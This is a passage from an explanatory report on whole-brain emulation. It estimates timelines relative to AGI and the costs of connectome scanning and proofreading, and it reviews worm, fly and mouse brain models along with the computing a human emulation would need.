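These add up to between 7 and 20 months. The author describes about six months as very optimistic, because some of the steps would have to overlap, and thinks more than a year is more realistic. The memo's summary gives a longer estimate, with emulation arriving several years after AGI. The fast case assumes that simulations do most of the research on neurons, that everything works the first time and that somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment.

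Finishing the human scan in two to four months is also possible only if the microscopes already exist. By the memo's rough calculation, a one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes, so a scan of two to four months would need 48,000 to 96,000. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. The author expects factories to build the microscopes during the neuron experiments, but the project would then have to order tens of thousands before its tests on mice had shown which molecules the microscopes needed to detect. A careful project would wait for those results, and building the microscopes would then add to the 20 months.

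Testing could take longer too. An emulated mouse that behaves normally for an hour may still have the wrong rules for long-term memory. To find out whether it remembers what a real mouse would remember after six months, experimenters need real mice that learned the same thing six months earlier. They could train those mice in advance, but if the test fails and they want to try a different task, they have to wait again. Tests on monkeys, which the author thinks a cautious project might want, would add more time.

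The timeline also starts later than the word "AGI" suggests, because the author assumes a superintelligent AI that removes every obstacle except the physical ones. A system that can do most office work might not be able to remove those obstacles, and laboratories would need time to start using it. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work within three years of becoming able to do 90% of it, and a 50% chance within ten years. Well-funded laboratories might move faster than most employers, but they would still have to deal with suppliers and regulators.

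Emulation could nevertheless arrive sooner if AGI comes first than if it doesn't. Suppose AGI arrives in 2034, Alexander's median date. If laboratories take three years to put it to full use and two more to complete the three steps, the first human emulation arrives in 2039, almost a decade before Schons's optimistic date. If AGI is delayed until the 2060s and gives no help, emulation could come first but arrive 20 years later than in the first scenario.

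### Whether anybody would still build one

An AGI that could help make emulations would also remove one of the main reasons for wanting them. The memo's author estimates that an emulation would cost far more to run than either a human worker or an AI doing the same job. If so, investors wouldn't pay for emulations as labour, and the money would have to come from people who wanted a particular person's mind, including those who hoped to survive as emulations.

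Hanson has argued that emulations could find work even if they arrived after computers had taken many jobs. They would run on the same hardware as other software, without the slowness of biological brains, so they might regain some of the tasks that humans had lost. He also expects AI to improve through many separate innovations, so it would still be bad at some kinds of work when emulations appeared. His argument is plausible if AI leaves such gaps, but by most definitions an AGI would leave few in mental work, and later systems would probably leave fewer.

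The memo's author thinks emulation would matter most if governments halted AI development soon after AGI, because emulations might then arrive before anybody built something much more powerful. Suppose that such a halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and that an emulation takes T months to build. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the halt would have collapsed during those Δ months. For a small Δ, the probability of that is about

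h · Δ · e^(−hT)

which is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The author guesses that $100 million of research before AGI would save about 0.3 months. With T at 12 months, this raises the chance of finishing in time by at most 0.9 percentage points.

The result depends on the guess of 0.3 months, which is so small because the author thinks a later AI could redo most of today's research very quickly. This is reasonable for software and theory, but less so for slow physical work that the AI couldn't speed up, such as growing neurons, building microscopes and training mice. If a larger effort finished enough of that work in advance to save three months, the gain would be about 10 percentage points. Laboratories that want emulation to follow AGI quickly should therefore do the slow physical work now and leave the tracing for later.

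## How far brain scanning is from a mouse and from a human

The largest brain anyone has fully mapped is a fruit fly's. The map covers about 166,000 neurons, while a mouse has around 70 million and a human 86 billion. How soon mouse and human brains are mapped depends on the imaging method, how much of the tracing can be automated, and how quickly the price falls.

### Electron microscopy

An electron microscope can resolve much finer detail than a light microscope. Technicians soak the tissue in osmium or another heavy metal, which sticks to membranes and so outlines every cell. They can then cut the whole sample into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image them one at a time. Or they can image the exposed face of the block, shave off a thin layer and image the new face. An ion beam can remove layers as thin as 5 nanometres, which makes fine axons easier to follow, but a diamond knife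 is faster over large areas.

Tracing neurons reliably requires images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of about 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. The fastest machines split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan neighbouring patches at once. Zanichelli and colleagues put these machines' top speed at 3.6 billion voxels per second, but their average speed at only 100 to 200 million, including downtime and sample changes. An advanced machine costs between $500,000 and $10 million, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years.

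Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopes. These microscopes show every cell in a block of tissue, as well as structures that nobody thought to look for. But the images are grey and show few of the molecules that modellers need to know about. Gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between neurons, are also hard to find in these images, as they are only about 2 nanometres wide.

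### Expansion microscopy

A conventional light microscope can't separate two points less than about 250 nanometres apart. Expansion microscopy, which dates from 2015, overcomes this limit by enlarging the tissue. Technicians embed a slice of brain in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, loosen the tissue's proteins so that it can stretch, and add water. If the gel swells sixteenfold in each direction, points that were about 16 nanometres apart in the brain end up 250 nanometres apart.

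In 2025 a team led by Tavakoli used this approach, which it called LICONN, to trace neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as the best electron-microscope methods. It resolved roughly 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. Because light microscopes can record several colours, the team could also label proteins in the same sample to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and to mark gap junctions. The team then trained software to predict some labels from the shape of the tissue alone, which could mean staining a large sample fewer times.

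However, LICONN is slow. It took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, partly because the team used a standard microscope. A faster instrument called ExA-SPIM records 946 million voxels per second, compared with LICONN's 17 million. It has imaged whole mouse brains, expanded threefold, in 24 hours per colour, but at a resolution far too coarse to trace every neuron. For Zanichelli and colleagues, the obvious next step is to combine LICONN's tissue preparation with faster optics like ExA-SPIM's.

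Expansion also creates a lot of material to handle. Swelling tissue sixteenfold in each direction multiplies its volume by 4,096, so a mouse brain would become about two litres of gel and a human brain about 5,000 litres. The stains must reach every part of the gel, and it must swell evenly because distortions make neighbouring pieces harder to join.

X-rays can image thicker samples with less cutting. An international collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to scan an entire human brain with them and has reached one cubic millimetre per minute. At that rate, a single machine could finish a human brain in a little over two years. The images will resolve only 300 nanometres, enough to show cells and long fibres but not synapses. Other researchers have used X-rays to resolve individual synapses in small, specially prepared samples.

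### Why tracing has cost more than imaging

An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images if each covers 20 nanometres of depth. Suppose, for illustration, that software follows it correctly from one image to the next 99.99% of the time. Its chance of reaching the end without a mistake is

0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.7%

At 99.999% accuracy the chance is still only about 61%. Some human axons run from the cortex to the lower spine, so there are hundreds of times as many opportunities for error. One break can detach all the synapses beyond it from their neuron, and a false join can add thousands of wrong connections.

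Faults in the images cause many of these mistakes. Sections tear or go missing, and neighbouring images don't always line up. The best alignment software misaligns as few as 0.06% of image pairs. At that rate, there would be about 30 misaligned pairs along the millimetre of axon, though not all of them would affect it.

Microscopes can run day and night, but people have had to correct the software's traces of neurons. Tracing a fly neuron by hand took an average of 11.2 hours in a 2018 project. FlyWire, which mapped a female fly's brain, cut this to about 19 minutes by having people correct software traces instead, but the project still took 33 person-years.

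Mouse neurons are larger and branch more, so proofreading a single one can take 40 hours. For a pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, that time covers only the local part of the axon. The work costs $400 at the $10 an hour that some outsourced proofreaders earn, and a laboratory that hires a tracing service can pay up to $1,000.

### What laboratories have mapped

The table gives the most complete maps with enough detail to show synapses.

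| Animal | Part mapped | Size | Date | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Whole nervous system | 300 neurons | 1986; about ten more since | Complete |
| Fruit fly, female | Brain | 140,000 neurons, over 50 million synapses | 2024 | Complete |
| Fruit fly, male | Brain and nerve cord | Over 166,000 neurons, 125 million connections | Released 2025, published in a journal 2026 | Complete |
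| Larval zebrafish | Brain | About 100,000 neurons | Several scans | Unfinished in September 2026 |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses | 2025 | About 1,700 neurons |
| Human | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | 16,000 cells, 150 million synapses | 2024 | 104 neurons in the first release |

The first worm connectome combined images from several animals, but the male fly's map comes from one individual. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Januszewski and Jain work at Google Research, which helped make the map. Another team recently released a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, so researchers can now compare the sexes and begin to see how much wiring varies between individuals.

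Sources disagree about whether the zebrafish connectome is complete. *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), a newsletter from a charity that promotes brain emulation, the Carboncopies Foundation, lists the zebrafish among the animals with complete connectomes. But nine months later, Januszewski and Jain, whose team is working on the zebrafish, still described the fully proofread map as "upcoming".

The mouse sample is about 0.2% of a whole brain, and people have proofread fewer than 2% of the sample's neurons. The human sample, which surgeons removed during an operation for epilepsy, is less than a millionth of a brain, but its images fill 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Expert reviewers needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the software's errors.

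Researchers are working on larger mouse samples. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started a five-year, $150 million programme to develop tools for mapping connections across the brain. Two of its projects each set out to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2 to 3% of the total. Changes in government funding seem to have affected the Harvard-led project in early 2025, but the technical work has apparently continued. According to Schons, the programme's larger aim is to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. Google's mouse work, as Januszewski and Jain described it in September 2026, covers only "a portion" of the brain.

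It took 38 years to get from a map of the worm's nervous system to the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. The step from fly to mouse multiplies the number of neurons by about as much as the step from worm to fly did, and is far larger in volume.

### What a mouse would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated what a complete mouse connectome would require. Schons reports that it expected 20 electron microscopes to run continuously for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. Proofreading, or correcting mistakes, would add $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron, and make up more than 95% of the total cost. The project could take up to 17 years.

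Zanichelli and colleagues give a similar estimate for the imaging. Twenty microscopes, each averaging 200 million voxels per second, would finish in about four years, which is 80 microscope-years of work. Elsewhere, based on the equipment for one of the 10-cubic-millimetre projects, they say that a five-year project would need 40 to 50 microscopes, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. The estimate of 80 may therefore assume that the microscopes run unusually smoothly.

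Their figure for proofreading, more than $1 billion, is much lower than Wellcome's. Estimates differ partly because neurons vary in size and complexity. About 52 million of a mouse's neurons are in its cerebellum, most of them small and relatively simple, and only 8.6 million are in the neocortex. At 40 hours per neuron and $10 an hour, proofreading the neocortex alone would cost $3.4 billion. Assuming 40 hours for every neuron in the brain would greatly overstate the work.

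By 2026 Schons thought a mouse connectome could take about five years and $100 million. Later in the same essay he put the first connectome in the "low hundreds of millions" and later ones in the tens of millions of dollars, assuming software will do almost all the proofreading. Even $300 million would be about 4% of the lowest total that Wellcome's figures imply.

Most of that reduction comes from better tracing. PATHFINDER, a tool that Google Research released in May 2025, generates many possible ways to join the fragments of a neuron. A separate neural network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, then uses a larger region to assess whether each result has a plausible shape. The developers report an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour.

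If that means an hour of a person's time, proofreading a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours and cost $74 million at $10 an hour. Without the 84-fold gain, the same calculation gives $6.3 billion, close to the bottom of Wellcome's range. So if the tool works as well on a whole brain as it did in its test, it could account for nearly all the difference between the two forecasts.

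Protein barcodes address the same problem by making neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to make neurons produce different combinations of 18 proteins. Antibodies then stain the proteins, so each combination acts like a colour. If a section is missing, software can look for the same combination on the other side of the gap. In a test on mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single colour, and fragments could be matched across hundreds of micrometres.

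The equipment is also cheaper. An ExA-SPIM microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000, a small fraction of the price of the most expensive electron microscopes.

### What nobody has shown at the scale of a mouse

Tests so far have covered about 1/500,000 of a mouse brain with LICONN and about 1/50,000 with E11 Bio's method. To extend either method to a whole brain, technicians would have to expand and stain thousands of slices without losing the thin axons at the slices' edges.

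Barcodes also have to reach nearly every neuron. The best virus that Zanichelli and colleagues mention for delivery through the bloodstream reaches 5 to 20% of the brain's cells. Within each neuron, the proteins must also spread to the ends of the axon, or the distant branches will have no colour to match. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, allow 262,144 combinations, so about 270 mouse neurons would share each one. Software can reduce this problem by also using a fragment's position to work out which neuron it belongs to.

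The cheap microscopes and the tracing tool haven't yet been combined either. PATHFINDER achieved its 84-fold gain on high-quality electron-microscope images, whereas the microscopes in Schons's plan use light. E11 Bio expanded its samples only fivefold, which gives a resolution of about 50 nanometres, too coarse to follow the thinnest axons by shape alone. The 2025 report notes that the PATHFINDER result comes from a preprint and still needs testing on other datasets. Google has since improved the tool by also training it on synthetic neurons, but Januszewski and Jain say that even a fly brain still takes years of human effort to verify and annotate.

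Given these gaps, $100 million is a target that assumes everything in the project works. But the gaps don't make Wellcome's $21 billion proofreading cost likely, because even a tenth of PATHFINDER's reported gain would cut it to about $2.5 billion.

### What a human would cost

These estimates use a volume of 500 cubic millimetres for a mouse brain, and a human brain is 2,400 times as large. The next table extends the 2025 report's speeds and equipment prices to a human brain by simple multiplication.

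| Method | Microscope-years for a mouse | Microscope-years for a human | Microscopes for a five-year human scan | Cost of those microscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy with 91 beams | 80 | 190,000 | 38,000 | $40–770 billion, with maintenance |
| Expansion microscopy at LICONN's speed | 370 | 890,000 | 180,000 | $31–45 billion |
| Expansion microscopy at ExA-SPIM's speed | 7 | 16,000 | 3,200 | $0.6–0.8 billion |

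The first row assumes that every electron microscope averages 200 million voxels per second. Its cost range is wide because microscope prices vary so much. Multiplying Wellcome's imaging costs for the mouse by 2,400 gives $480–720 billion, so the upper half of the range seems more realistic for machines this fast.

The second row uses a method that already works on small samples, and assumes that its microscopes cost the same as an ExA-SPIM. The third row is much cheaper, but it assumes LICONN's resolution at a speed that ExA-SPIM has reached only at a coarser resolution. It also assumes that the brain is imaged only once. A project that needed five rounds of staining to see enough proteins would have to image the whole brain five times, which would increase the 16,000 microscope-years to 80,000.

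None of these costs include technicians, chemicals, computing or storage. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the raw images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, while all the world's digital storage was forecast to total about 16 zettabytes in 2025. Compression software can already shrink electron-microscope images 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would reduce the human brain images to around 20 exabytes. The largest commercial data centres hold several exabytes each, so storage would be expensive but possible.

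Proofreading would again be a serious obstacle. At PATHFINDER's reported speed, proofreading a human brain would take about 18 billion hours, or a year's work for nine million people, and cost about $180 billion at $10 an hour. An 84-fold improvement may be enough for a mouse, but a human scan needs software whose output people rarely have to correct.

Schons assumes that the software will be that good and multiplies his mouse estimate by about 1,000. At today's prices for equipment and storage, this gives roughly $100 billion for the first human connectome. Later ones would cost less because the microscopes could be reused. His budget for a whole human emulation in the late 2040s is tens of billions of dollars, so he must expect scanning to become several times cheaper by then.

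Laboratories can reliably process samples a millimetre thick, but cutting a brain into slices that thin gets harder as the brain gets bigger, and a human brain is about 14 by 17 by 9 centimetres. Barcoding is also difficult in humans, because neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive. A project could image a donated brain after death, but it could barcode the brain only if the donor had already received the viruses. Better tracing software therefore looks more practical than barcodes for a human scan.

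### From a mouse to a human as prices fall

If a laboratory had just scanned a mouse for $1 billion, the wait until somebody could scan a human would depend on how quickly the cost per neuron fell. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the work by Zanichelli, Schons and their colleagues, charts that cost falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. That is 14 halvings in 44 years, or about one every three years.

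The wait follows the same formula as for computing hardware, with 3.15 years per halving instead of two. As before, 1,200 is the ratio of human to mouse neurons, and k is the human budget divided by the mouse budget:

wait in years = 3.15 × log₂(1,200 / k)

With the same $1 billion, the wait is about 32 years. With $100 billion, k is 100, and the price has to fall only twelvefold, which takes about 11 years.

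However, the three-year halving time depends on a forecast that the cost will reach $1 per neuron by 2030. By about 2024 the cost had fallen from $16,500 to around $100 per neuron for small animals, halving every five years. To meet the forecast, it would have to halve about every 11 months. The wait differs greatly between these rates.

| Trend | Time per halving | Human scan for $1 billion | Human scan for $100 billion |
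|---|---|---|---|
| Past costs only, 1986–2024 | 5.2 years | 53 years | 19 years |
| Past costs and forecast, 1986–2030 | 3.15 years | 32 years | 11 years |
| Forecast only, 2024–2030 | 11 months | 9 years | 3 years |

The past trend also combines figures from different animals. The $100 figure is for small ones, while Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron for rodents. To map a mouse brain for $1 billion, the total cost would have to fall to roughly $10 per neuron. To map a human brain for the same amount, it would have to fall to about one cent. If costs halved every three years, going from $1,000 to $10 would take around 20 years. Schons's five-year plan for the mouse therefore needs a sudden improvement in tracing, which PATHFINDER may provide.

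A laboratory couldn't count on a second improvement of that kind after the mouse. Once software has replaced nearly all the proofreaders, most of the remaining cost is in microscopes, tissue processing and data. Those costs might fall steadily as factories build more instruments, but a further hundredfold drop would need a new imaging method or much faster microscopes. The human brain also has a lower density of neurons, which makes the wait a little longer. In these estimates it has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's brain, which adds one more halving, or about three years at the middle rate.

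The 9-year and 3-year waits therefore look too short, unless the tracing software improves greatly after the mouse scan or the mouse project pays for technology it barely uses. For a project with $100 billion, a wait of 10 to 20 years seems more likely. Waiting for the same $1 billion price would probably take several decades.

These waits affect how suddenly emulation could begin. Sandberg's model gives scanning a single date, but the cost of scanning, like that of computing, grows with the size of the brain. If scanning is the last technology to arrive, people should see it coming, because researchers will scan a whole mouse brain first, then perhaps a monkey's, and the price of each will help people estimate the price of scanning a human brain. There may also be partial human scans, which *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists among the projects that a billion dollars would make possible.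 Scanning a 1% sample would test the microscopes and software on human tissue long before anybody could afford to scan the rest.

A government could shorten this warning by spending more, but it couldn't easily hide the effort, because even the cheapest five-year human scan in the table needs 3,200 microscopes, many times what manufacturers now make in a year. But progress would be gradual only until the first complete scan that modellers can use, because copying that scan would cost almost nothing.

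## How far brain models and computers are from running a mammal

Biologists have complete wiring maps of the worm and the fruit fly, and one modern graphics processor can run a simple model of either nervous system. But nobody has emulated either animal, because there is no accurate model of either brain. Emulating a mouse would require an accurate model with about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a much bigger computer.

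### What a virtual worm can do

BAAIWorm, which a team led by Zhao published in 2024, connects a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body with 96 muscles. As the body moves, it senses different signals, which affect its next movement. The virtual worm crawls in a zigzag towards an attractive chemical, as a real worm does.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, BAAIWorm includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons. The BAAIWorm team had electrical measurements for only five representative neurons, so it set the electrical properties of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. It then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between simulated neurons resembled those in recordings. When the team deleted the synapses, the worm could no longer crawl forward properly, so its movement depends on the wiring. But many combinations of synapse strengths could produce similar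 correlations, so the match doesn't show that BAAIWorm has the real ones. Its synapses also never change, so it can't learn to avoid a smell that it associates with harm, as a real worm can.

Another team, led by Simeon, left out the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Each doubling of the training data cut the error of the best-scaling network by a factor of about 1.6. If that trend held, predicting accurately two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even then the result would be a simulation, because the networks don't reproduce the causes of the activity.

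### Why a map of the worm hasn't been enough

Imaging a crawling worm is difficult, and electrodes don't solve the problem. To record a neuron's voltage directly, an experimenter has to cut through the worm's tough outer layer and hold it still, and can measure only one or a few cells at a time. The volunteers behind OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, therefore had to borrow many ion-channel values from other species.

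The wiring map also leaves out much of the communication between neurons. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift beyond the synapse and affect distant cells. Biologists have so far matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors. A team led by Randi switched on neurons with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, largely because of chemicals released outside synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no worm simulation that includes neuropeptides.

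Worms also vary more than their reputation suggests. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so combining one worm's wiring with another's activity will introduce errors. No laboratory has all the skills needed to collect all the data from the same animals. In 2023 a group led by Haspel proposed to work out what every neuron does by stimulating each one and recording the others. This would take thousands of hours of experiments, and the group hasn't published a budget.

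Some of these problems would be smaller in a mammal. Most worm neurons send graded signals instead of spikes, and their small voltage changes are hard to detect. Biologists understand the electrical behaviour of mouse cortical neurons quite well, so the worm's 40-year delay doesn't mean that emulating a mouse would take as long once its brain is mapped. The chemical signals are a problem in both animals, however. Researchers have found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain but have sensors for only a few of them.

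### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The best evidence that wiring can go a long way comes from the fruit fly. Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, led a team that built a model of about 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires if it reaches a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

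w_ij = W × s_i × n_ij

where n_ij is the number of synapses between them on the map, and s_i is +1 if neuron i excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. Software had predicted which neurons do which. W is a single number that applies to every synapse in the brain. The team chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

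With only this number to adjust, the model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. The team compared the model with recordings from real flies, including flies in which they had silenced or switched on particular neurons. The model also showed that one group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, which nobody had known.

This is a good result for people who hope to copy brains without understanding them. But most of the tests involved feeding and grooming, where signals travel a fairly short distance from a sense organ to a muscle and the wiring strongly limits what can happen. Unlike a living brain, which is always active, the model is silent until somebody stimulates it. It has no direct electrical connections, treats dopamine as an ordinary excitatory signal, and doesn't learn. These tests don't show whether it would predict what a fly does over an afternoon.

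### A fly brain in a virtual body

Shiu's model has no body, but other groups have built detailed virtual flies that walk, groom and fly. People who watch a video of one can easily think that somebody has emulated the animal. The table shows which parts came from real flies.

| Model | Copied from flies | Trained or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Shiu's brain model | Wiring of one female's brain | Effect of each neuron on others, one strength for all synapses, no activity at rest |
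| Lappalainen's visual system | Wiring of a small region, repeated 721 times to make 45,000 neurons | Properties of neurons and synapses, trained to detect motion in film scenes |
| NeuroMechFly | Body shape from X-ray scans | Relatively simple controllers for movement |
| Vaxenburg's fly | Body shape from microscope images, paths of real flies | An artificial neural network trained to walk and fly like them |

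The 2024 version of NeuroMechFly uses Lappalainen's model of the fly visual system to follow another fly, so part of a real wiring map already helps to control a virtual body. Vaxenburg's simulated fly performs rapid turns and flies through winding trenches, but its controller doesn't use fly wiring.

Somebody could also connect Shiu's brain model to one of these bodies and make a fly that walks to sugar and eats it. But the FlyWire map stops at the neck, and the circuits that control a fly's legs and wings are in its nerve cord, so something else would have to move them. If the brain model only chooses between "walk" and "turn" and a trained program does the walking, the most impressive part of the demonstration is ordinary AI. The newer map of a male fly includes the nerve cord, so it could fill this gap.

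A more demanding test would be to silence the same neuron in the virtual fly and a real one, and see whether both stumble in the same way.

### Larger brains with less real wiring

Models of the mouse brain so far cover only parts of it. In 2020 the Allen Institute published a model of a column of mouse visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons, or 0.3% of the brain's neurons, with 52,000 of them modeled in biological detail. The builders estimated the connections from many experiments and tuned them until the neurons in each layer fired at realistic rates. The model responded to moving patterns much as a mouse's cortex does, and later experiments confirmed some of its predictions about the wiring. But in 2023 another team found that, despite the realistic firing rates, electrical currents in the model flowed differently from those in real mice, and the team had to adjust the connections again.

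The Blue Brain Project, which began before large wiring maps existed, modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex. Its software placed connections where the branches of two cells came close together, then removed some to make the density realistic. Critics objected that this method produces a plausible brain rather than a copy of a real one.

Models with as many neurons as a human brain already exist, but hardly any of their wiring was measured in a real brain. Yamazaki and colleagues simulated 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum on Japan's K supercomputer, 578 times slower than real time. Lu and colleagues ran 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They used MRI scans to estimate how strongly regions of the brain connect, then tuned the model until it resembled recordings of blood flow. Each cortical neuron in their model received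 1,000 synapses on average, compared with about 10,000 in the human neocortex (164 trillion synapses divided by 16 billion neurons). No neuron in either model corresponds to a particular neuron in a real brain, so these projects tested computers more than theories of the brain.

### The missing data

Zanichelli and colleagues describe today's models as "severely data-constrained" and consider the lack of data a more fundamental limitation than hardware. Ordinary equipment can run models of the worm and the fly, which supports their view.

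Modellers mainly lack data on wiring and activity from the same individual. The largest such dataset from a mammal covers the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex mentioned earlier. Before scanning it, researchers recorded about 75,000 of its neurons for nearly 20 hours. The recorded neurons were all excitatory and made up roughly one in a thousand of the mouse's neurons.

Even complete recordings wouldn't be enough to show which neurons drive which. If two neurons always fire together, the first may drive the second, or a third may drive both. To find out, experimenters have to switch neurons on or off and see what changes. A fly's 140,000 neurons form almost 20 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test. But only about 0.01% of those pairs, around two million, share a synapse, and a team led by Pospisil proposed testing just those. This shortcut would miss effects that spread outside synapses,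 and in the worm those effects were common.

A chemical can affect two cells differently if they have different receptors. Most wiring maps don't show receptors, so modellers usually assume that each type of neuron has the same effect on every cell it connects to, as Shiu did.

Adding data from more animals may not be enough to improve brain models. Researchers trained a model on two hours of brain activity from a larval zebrafish, and adding recordings from two other fish did not improve it. This single result is weak evidence, but if data from different animals can't easily be combined, each emulation may need far more data from a single brain than anyone has collected.

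### Models whose synapses never change

Plasticity is probably the hardest of the missing pieces, because it covers very different processes on very different timescales.

| Change | How long it takes | How well modellers can reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A synapse weakens or strengthens with rapid use | Milliseconds to seconds | Simple models fit experiments well |
| Synapses store what the brain has learned | Minutes to hours, lasting for days or longer | Rules match particular laboratory experiments |
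| Synapses form and disappear | Days to weeks | Poorly |

A model with frozen synapses can do anything that depends only on what the brain already knows. Shiu's fly model can start feeding, and Lappalainen's model of the fly visual system can detect motion. A frozen copy of a person might recognise a face, speak its native language and recall its childhood. It could also keep track of a sentence, since the brain holds some information briefly in neural activity.

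A frozen emulation would be unable to form lasting memories and might also become unstable. Real neurons adjust themselves to keep their activity within a healthy range. Without this adjustment, a small error in the model could grow until the network stopped firing or fired uncontrollably. The 2026 memo on emulation and AI guesses that a frozen emulation would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, though nobody has tested this. If it lasted an hour, its owner could get short pieces of work from it by restarting it from the same saved state.

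A wrong learning rule could be worse than none, because it would gradually change the emulation's habits and moods. Drugs and lack of sleep change how people learn and feel by acting on the molecules that control plasticity, so fairly small errors in the rule may matter.

Researchers can't directly watch the rule by which synapses change. They would need to follow the same synapses in fine detail for hours or days, but the microscopes that show enough detail require dead tissue. Neurons in a dish are easier to study, though they may not behave as they do in a brain. The memo estimates that measuring how one such neuron changes would cost $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, including equipment, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what's needed, which depends mostly on whether neurons of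 the same type follow the same rules in every setting.

If they do, the expense is largely a one-off, because modellers could use the same rules for every brain they scan.

### Inferring function from structure

Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning from small animals how structure determines function, then applying this to mammals. Their plan depends on how much a scan can reveal.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Holler and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that a synapse's size is linked to its strength. They measured signals between pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope. Modellers could therefore roughly estimate the strength of every synapse in a scanned mouse brain from its size, without recording from that brain. This would be much better than using a single value for the whole brain.

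Besides the strength of each synapse, builders would have to predict how fast it acts, how quickly it weakens with repeated use, and which ion channels each neuron has. A method trained on flies might also fail on mice, so they should test it on mammals as early as possible. The mouse sample with 75,000 recorded neurons is well suited to this, because they could predict the neurons' activity from the scan alone and compare it with the recordings.

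### What a human model would need from today's computers

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needs of what they call a moderately complex model. Each neuron has five compartments with realistic ion channels, each synapse can tire and recover, and the computer updates everything 10,000 times a second. The data behind their estimate give these totals for a human brain in real time:

Neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million = 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second

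Synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 = 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second

Synapses account for 98% of the work, so the total is also about 1.4 × 10^19. An H100, a chip that many AI companies use, can do about 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second of the kind a brain model needs. Simple division gives roughly 200,000 chips. (H100s reach much higher speeds in AI, but only by using circuits designed for a type of arithmetic that brain models rarely use.)

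Computing speed alone is a misleading guide to the number of chips needed, because the chips also have to store the synapses and move their data. At 16 bytes each, the synapses would fill 2.7 petabytes, or the memory of 34,000 H100s. Reading all of them 10,000 times a second would require the combined memory bandwidth of about nine million H100s.

Most of this computation is unnecessary, because a typical neuron fires only about once a second and a synapse's state fades predictably between spikes. The program can wait until a spike arrives and then calculate the synapse's new state in about 100 operations, instead of using 80,000 every second. The memo uses this method, adds long-term plasticity and stores some numbers less precisely. The next table shows how many H100s each limit requires with these changes.

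| Limit | Every synapse updated at every step | Synapses updated only when a spike arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | 209,000 | About 5,000 |
| Memory size | 34,000 | About 40,000 |
| Memory speed | 9 million | 12,000–36,000 |

Memory size is now the main limit, partly because plasticity doubles the data for each synapse. The memo's range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with a central figure of 20,000. The figures below 40,000 assume that engineers can delete the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model. The last row also assumes one spike per neuron per second. At three per second, still within the normal range for human cortex, it would take 36,000 to 109,000 chips to provide enough memory speed, which could then become the main limit again.

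Even so, a large enough computer is feasible. The Allen Institute expects a human emulation to need something like an entire data centre, and such data centres exist. The first version of Colossus, a cluster built by the AI company xAI, had 100,000 H100 chips. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, more than the 3.5 or so that the adjusted model needs. About 12,000 newer chips with 288 gigabytes each could also hold the model.

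Real programs run much less efficiently than such estimates suggest. Lu and colleagues used 14,000 processors to simulate simpler neurons with far fewer synapses, and their model still ran at least 65 times slower than real time. Their processors were older and had less memory, but even with newer ones, engineers would probably need years to write software that comes close to the theoretical speed.

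### A mouse would be much easier

A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human. By the same method, simulating its brain would take about 1.4 × 10^16 operations per second, or 200 H100s without any of the savings. Zanichelli and colleagues' figure is more than a hundred times lower, but it seems to count only the neurons. Their memory estimate of 1 to 2 terabytes would fill the memory of 13 to 25 H100s, or about twice as many with long-term plasticity.

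Cloud companies charge roughly $2 per chip per hour, so 200 chips cost about $400 an hour. Many university laboratories could afford that for short experiments, so hardware isn't the obstacle to emulating a mouse at this level of detail.

### What an emulated person would cost to run

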